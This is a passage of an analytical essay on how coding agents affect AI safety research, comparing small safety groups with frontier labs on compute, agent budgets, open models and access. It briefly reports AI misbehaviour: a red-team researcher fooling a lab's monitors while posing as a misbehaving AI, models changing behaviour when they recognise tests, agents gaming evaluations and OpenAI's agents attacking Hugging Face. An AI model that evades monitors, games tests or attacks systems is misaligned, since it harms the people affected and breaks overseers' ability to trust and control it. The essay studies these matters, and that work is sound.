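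More trials may not produce more successes. A commenter on Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift reports testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones "about as often as before". That could mean the same number of good ideas per month, in which case the extra tests yielded no additional ones, or the same share of tested ideas, in which case more testing does find more good ideas.

### Compute and review as earlier limits

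Computing power may become a bottleneck before human judgment does, at least at frontier labs. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. This suggests that OpenAI had more experiments it considered worth running than chips to run them on, although it doesn't show that the replacement experiments were equally valuable.

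METR found less sign of a shortage in its study of Anthropic. thezvi quotes the study's main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of this acceleration to AI, and staff said the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working autonomously. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months.

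METR isn't confident about this last conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The findings are about model capabilities, so they don't show that safety research is equally free of bottlenecks.

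A small safety group is more likely to run short of review time than computing power. The sycophancy sweep costs less than $200, but someone still has to read the answers. AI can take over part of this work. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Anthropic's security monitoring shows how little of the agents' work people can check themselves. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and that people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. These checks are for dangerous behaviour, not research errors, and most of the transcripts may need no human attention. But if people read so few transcripts, they depend on the software to choose the right ones.

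Some review requires judgment. Software can check that all 27 runs used the right settings, but deciding whether longer answers explain the lower score is part of interpreting the result. Better tools can remove a delay caused by the first kind of review, whereas a delay caused by the second kind means that judgment is the bottleneck.

### Were concepts the limit all along?

Faster experiments would help much less if safety research mainly lacks concepts. Agents could work on weak-to-strong supervision only after somebody saw that it could stand in for the problem of supervising smarter systems. Without that idea, the agents would have had no score to improve. Researchers who don't yet know what would count as evidence of honesty in a very capable model can't find out just by running more of their current tests.

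Anthropic disagrees that human judgment becomes the bottleneck in AI research as a whole. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at this kind of work. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is consistent with this argument. But capabilities researchers have many agreed metrics for measuring progress, so the argument applies mainly to the areas of safety research that also have good metrics.

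Experiments can also lead to new concepts. An unexpected result may show that two behaviours people call sycophancy have different causes, and automation produces more unexpected results by making it easier to run more experiments. But somebody still has to recognise that a strange result is interesting and not a bug. The argument that concepts are the bottleneck is therefore strongest where researchers can't say what they would measure.

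### What would count against each answer

| Answer | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Judgment becomes scarce | Experts who don't know who chose the questions rate agents' choices as highly as experienced researchers' choices, and the results prove as useful |
| Designing evaluations becomes the scarce skill | Agents design evaluations that other agents can't game, or projects with sound evaluations still get stuck |
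| Cheap trials replace judgment | For the same cost, a few ideas chosen by experts beat a large unselected search on a fresh test |
| Compute or review runs out first | A team gets twice the chips and reviewers but produces no more results that hold up |
| Concepts were always the limit | Many cheap experiments answer a question that people thought required a new idea |

Existing studies give partial results for two of these tests. Agents given human ideas did no better on the ten alignment failures than agents without them, which supports the view that trials that are easy to run can replace judgment, at least where results can be scored. However, the agents' failure on the two unpublished papers supports the view that judgment is scarce.

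Both findings fit the search example. When a trustworthy score exists and each trial costs a few dollars, designing the score is probably the bottleneck. When each trial costs thousands of dollars, the limits set by computing power and by the choice of experiments are linked, because better choices use less computing power. For questions without an agreed score, people still have to choose what to study and interpret what they find. Much safety research lacks an agreed score, so judgment seems more likely to be the bottleneck there than in capabilities research.

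### Can people keep their judgment, and can juniors acquire it?

Researchers who no longer build experiments may lose judgment as well as familiarity with their code. Debugging teaches people which results usually come from mistakes and which settings a method is sensitive to. Nobody seems to have tested whether safety researchers lose this knowledge when agents build and debug their experiments.

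The evidence so far is anecdotal. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic selected these comments from internal discussions, and they don't show that anybody's decisions got worse. Losing track of a project also doesn't necessarily mean losing the ability to judge one.

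The problem may be greater for junior researchers. According to Anthropic, new employees usually start with tasks someone else has specified, then design their own approach to a goal they are given, and finally decide which problems are worth working on. Agents are taking over the specified tasks first. If people learned to design experiments partly by carrying out other people's, fewer junior researchers will learn that way.

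Junior researchers may also have less contact with senior colleagues. An Anthropic employee observed that people used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that asking Claude instead means losing chances to collaborate. A senior colleague who helps with a script may also point out that the experiment isn't worth running, which an agent asked only to fix the script may not do.

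On the other hand, people get more practice when experiments take less work. A junior who used to finish two experiments a year might finish ten with agents, and would find out five times as often whether a question was good. This could build judgment faster, provided the junior predicts each result and works out the reason for any wrong prediction. Someone who just asks an agent for ten reports may learn very little. Both the hope and the worry are still opinions.

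A training programme could test them by randomly assigning half of its newcomers to build their first experiment by hand and the other half to use agents throughout. Six months later, both groups would predict the results of new experiments and look for planted faults in others. They could also take a version of Anthropic's next-step test, in which they see a real project up to a difficult moment and say what they would do next. The programme should count how many experiments each newcomer completed, because the group with agents may gain more from extra practice than it loses by not writing the code.

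Agents' logs could provide the teaching material, because they include the failed ideas that papers leave out. A mentor could show a junior the log up to just before an idea fails and ask whether to continue. Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on these logs, so the same material could help both juniors and models get better at deciding which results to pursue.

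## Do coding agents narrow the gap between small safety groups and frontier labs?

Coding agents help small safety groups most by making up for a shortage of engineers. They help much less with access to chips and unreleased models, and heavy agent use is expensive enough to create a new gap. Nobody seems to have compared how much the output of small groups and labs has grown, so the last column of the table gives rough judgments.

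| Part of the gap | What a frontier lab has | What agents change for a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Teams that build and maintain experiments | A lot |
| Shared research code | Tested internal tools that new projects can reuse | A fair amount, together with public tools |
| Computing power | Enough chips to train frontier models | Little |
| Agent budgets | Hundreds or thousands of dollars per researcher per day | They create this gap |
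| Model internals and training data | Weights, training records and logs of its own models | Nothing directly |
| Early access | New models before their public release | Nothing |

### Engineers and shared code

Some projects used to need several engineers even if one researcher could design them. An experiment with paid contractors, for example, needs a web interface, a database and a way to check the contractors' work. A researcher can now ask agents to build all three. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they can complete tasks that would take people weeks.

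Labs can also reuse tested code from earlier projects, so their researchers rarely start from nothing. Small groups can get some of the same benefit from public tools such as Inspect and Petri. METR has also released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at very large scale in the cloud.

Published research environments may be even more useful than tools. A small group that reuses the code from the weak-to-strong study or the study of ten alignment failures gets carefully designed tests without having to design them itself, along with any loopholes they contain.

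Safety groups that use coding agents still need engineers. METR's staff use Claude Code heavily, but between March and June METR converted some of its strongest infrastructure contractors to full-time roles.

### How far behind are open models?

Small groups can use open-weight models both as coding agents and as the subjects of experiments. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of these models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Its previous estimate was three months and 7 points.

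For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released its open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. The margins of error for all three scores overlap, so the average lag is more reliable than any single comparison.

The true lag may be longer. In one comparison, the gap on private benchmarks, which developers can't train their models to pass, was nearly twice as large as the gap on public ones. But outside companies often host the open models in private tests, and a poorly configured copy could make a model look worse than it is. The index also can't measure the models that labs use internally before announcing them.

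Open models can now do much of the engineering. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. No company can withdraw such a model from a small group that uses it, which is also an advantage.

The advantage is larger for interpretability, since a researcher outside OpenAI can read the activations of Kimi K2.6 but not those of GPT-5.5. A finding about one model may not apply to the other, though, because their developers used different data and training methods.

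### What OpenAI's agent budget would cost a small group

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agent time a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Both figures are based on the API prices an outside customer would pay.

For a group of ten researchers who work 250 days a year, the cost would be:

- at the median rate, 10 × $600 × 250 = $1.5 million a year
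- at the 90th-percentile rate, 10 × $7,000 × 250 = $17.5 million a year
- with nine people at the median rate and one at the 90th percentile, $3.1 million a year

The same ten people would cost $3 million a year at $150 an hour, which is what Anthropic paid human researchers in one of its studies. Matching OpenAI's median rate of agent use would add half as much again to the group's wage bill, and matching the 90th percentile would add almost six times as much. OpenAI presumably pays less than API prices to run its own models, so the same amount of agent use probably costs a small group more.

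No safety organisation seems to have published comparable figures for its own agents, but the budgets of individual studies give some idea of what smaller sums can buy. The Princeton-led team that gave agents two unpublished research questions allowed $3,000 per question for model use. An OpenAI researcher spending at the median rate would use that up in five days, and one at the 90th percentile would use it up in less than half a day. Anthropic's whole weak-to-strong study, including its chips, cost about as much as 30 days of agent use at the median rate.

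A group could also get much of the benefit for far less. At $60 per researcher per day, a tenth of OpenAI's median, ten people would spend $150,000 a year. In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so $60 would pay for 15 hours. That is enough to run nearly two agents for a full working day, which is plenty for a project like the sycophancy experiment.

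Money also can't be the only limit, since OpenAI's researchers differ so much in how they use agents. Fortune (2026) suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them more sparingly and hesitantly. If so, a small group whose members delegate well could outdo a richer group whose members don't.

The price of agents may still become a bigger problem. Epoch AI's June 2026 newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage could raise prices or tighten usage limits, and a group that buys its tokens would be affected sooner than a lab that owns its models.

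### Chips

A lack of chips rarely limits experiments as cheap as the sycophancy sweep, but it does limit groups that want to study the larger open models.

Qwen3-235B, for example, is an open model with 235 billion weights. Fine-tuning all of them takes about 3,760 gigabytes of memory, or at least 47 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips would be spread over six machines, and agents are still unreliable at training across machines. If the researcher freezes the original weights, they take about 470 gigabytes, which fits on one machine with eight of these chips.

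Hosted fine-tuning services are another way around the problem. The researcher sends data and settings, and the company that runs the service manages the machines. This suits a study that compares data mixes, but the service may not allow a new training method.

Computing power could also matter more in future. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn hopes for safety methods that improve predictably as people spend more on computing, and asks which could make good use of $1 billion. One candidate is training a monitor against a second model that keeps trying to evade it, which he thinks could use more than $1 million of computing power and keep improving. If the best safety research comes to depend on spending at this scale, small groups will fall behind however good their agents are.

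### Restricted releases and blocked requests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners. The public first got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in June. So for about two months, most small groups had to use weaker agents than Anthropic's researchers did.

Hobbhahn had argued in 2025 for the opposite order, with safety teams and trusted outside partners getting new models first. The forecaster who expects capabilities research to speed up before safety research similarly suggested that a company could use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities.

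Fable 5 also came with a restriction that users would not be told about when it was applied. According to the system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), Anthropic would make the model less effective at frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, altering the model's activations or applying a small amount of fine-tuning.

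Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That could still be a large share of the affected organisations' own traffic. If they made up exactly 0.1% of all organisations and had average traffic, the restriction would apply to 30% of it.

The essay's author and several friends in safety research couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the hidden restriction, and they were very hesitant to use Fable. Such a restriction is particularly harmful in an experiment because, if an agent writes a worse training pipeline than it could have, the researcher may conclude that the training method doesn't work.

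Anthropic gave up the secrecy within days. "We made the wrong tradeoff", the company told WIRED in a statement that Willison quotes. It kept the restriction, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes how it works now. When Fable 5 or 5.1 blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, an Opus model normally answers instead and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the request stops unless the customer has set up a replacement model.

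The blocked category covers a "narrow set" of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, the design of AI chips and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. The sycophancy experiment shouldn't fall into it. Other safety work may run into the blocks on hacking and biology. For example, a researcher who tests whether models can write exploits may need an agent to write some. The safeguards also check files and search results, so they could block an unrelated request because a repository contains exploit code.

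Researchers on forums have reported that their requests were blocked, but these reports are hard to interpret. One person got a weaker model while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Another stopped using Fable because it hit the "AI research guard rails" so often, but explained that the error message was generic, so some other safeguard may have been responsible. Anthropic reports that, as of September, its blocks on frontier model development were among those with the fewest false positives.

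A safety group could check this itself by sending Fable 200 of its ordinary requests and counting the blocks. If there were none, the true block rate for that kind of work would probably be below 1.5%.

OpenAI has made access cheaper for some academics. Its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, from November 2026, announces free ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for up to 200,000 researchers. It offers 50,000 new grants, each covering the recipient and up to two collaborators. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI offers 12 months of free ChatGPT Plus to researchers in India*, the programme is for faculty and postdoctoral researchers at selected institutions. A safety nonprofit outside a university would probably not qualify, and a Plus subscription is unlikely to replace an agent budget of hundreds of dollars a day.

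### Access inside the labs

Agents can't give a small group a company's weights, training data or internal logs. Only the company can share those, and in 2026 several companies began to share more with outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

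Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed to let outside researchers work inside their companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports the terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* give the terms at OpenAI.

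| Outside group | Company | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six researchers with company laptops and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on the largest reinforcement-learning run |
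| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms differ considerably. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications but can ask METR to remove narrowly defined information such as customer data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics consider the November agreements much weaker. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)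 but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Once a group has access, agents can help it make better use of the time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and one researcher from another nonprofit investigated, with only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to agents. But one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out key details.

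Faster engineering also helps when outsiders get a model shortly before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received its first version of the model 12 days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment, partly because of the time needed to develop its experiments. Agents could shorten that development work, but not the time needed to interpret the results.

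Most small groups have no such access. With good agents, a new group of three might write software as good as METR's, but it would still lack the reputation that persuades a company to give it access.

### Which questions can a small group answer?

| Question | What it requires | Can a small group do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Does fine-tuning make an open model less sycophantic? | An open model and a few chips | Yes |
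| Can an auditing method find a flaw that researchers planted? | A small model trained to have the flaw | Yes |
| How often does a released closed model mislead its users? | The API and a budget for model use | Yes, unless safeguards block the test |
| Does a closed model behave well only because it recognises a test? | Ideally its activations or raw reasoning | Only in part |
| Does a frontier training run reward deception? | Versions of the model from during training, and the training environments | No |
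| Would a lab's monitors catch a misbehaving agent? | The lab's internal systems | No |

Small teams have already published useful work that required no special access. The Princeton-led team needed only commercial models and rented machines, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues worked mainly from papers and files that another team's agents had produced.

Outside researchers have a harder time establishing whether a model recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour, so their answers alone are less informative. An outside researcher can make the test more realistic, but someone with access to the model's internals can also look there for signs that the model recognises the test.

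Studying a lab's monitors requires working inside the lab, because API access is not enough. A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes, the notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, since the company can monitor their reasoning.

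An answer that seems settled by a small group's experiments can also change at larger scale. Many university teams could have run the weak-to-strong experiments on small models, but they could not have run the production trial, which found no clear benefit.

### An absolute gain may still leave small groups further behind

A small group can do much more research with coding agents and still fall further behind a frontier lab. Suppose the group produces 10 units of research a year and the lab produces 100. If agents double the output of both, the lab still produces ten times as much, and its lead grows from 90 units to 180.

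The ratio of the lab's output to the group's would shrink if computing power limits the lab more than it limits the group. In the earlier example based on shares of spending, the same researcher uplift of 2.83 made a small safety group's research 2.6 times as fast but frontier model development only 1.4 times as fast. The group would then produce 26 units and the lab 140, or about five times as much as the group, down from ten times. To keep a tenfold lead with the same number of chips, the lab would need an uplift of about 17, far above any estimate for 2026.

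But that calculation compares a small safety group with a whole lab. A safety team inside the lab runs many of the same small experiments, so it should gain about as much from agents as the outside group. If the lab's team can also spend $600 per researcher per day and use the next model before its release, it will probably gain more. Agents may therefore help small groups keep up with the development of new models but not catch up with the labs' own safety teams. The calculation also assumes that the lab's computing power stays the same, but OpenAI's has been growing.

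How much the ratio matters depends on the group's purpose. A sound study of sycophancy is no less useful because a lab published ten others that year. The ratio matters a great deal to a group that checks a lab's safety claims, because the lab's agents give the group more models, experiments and claims to check.
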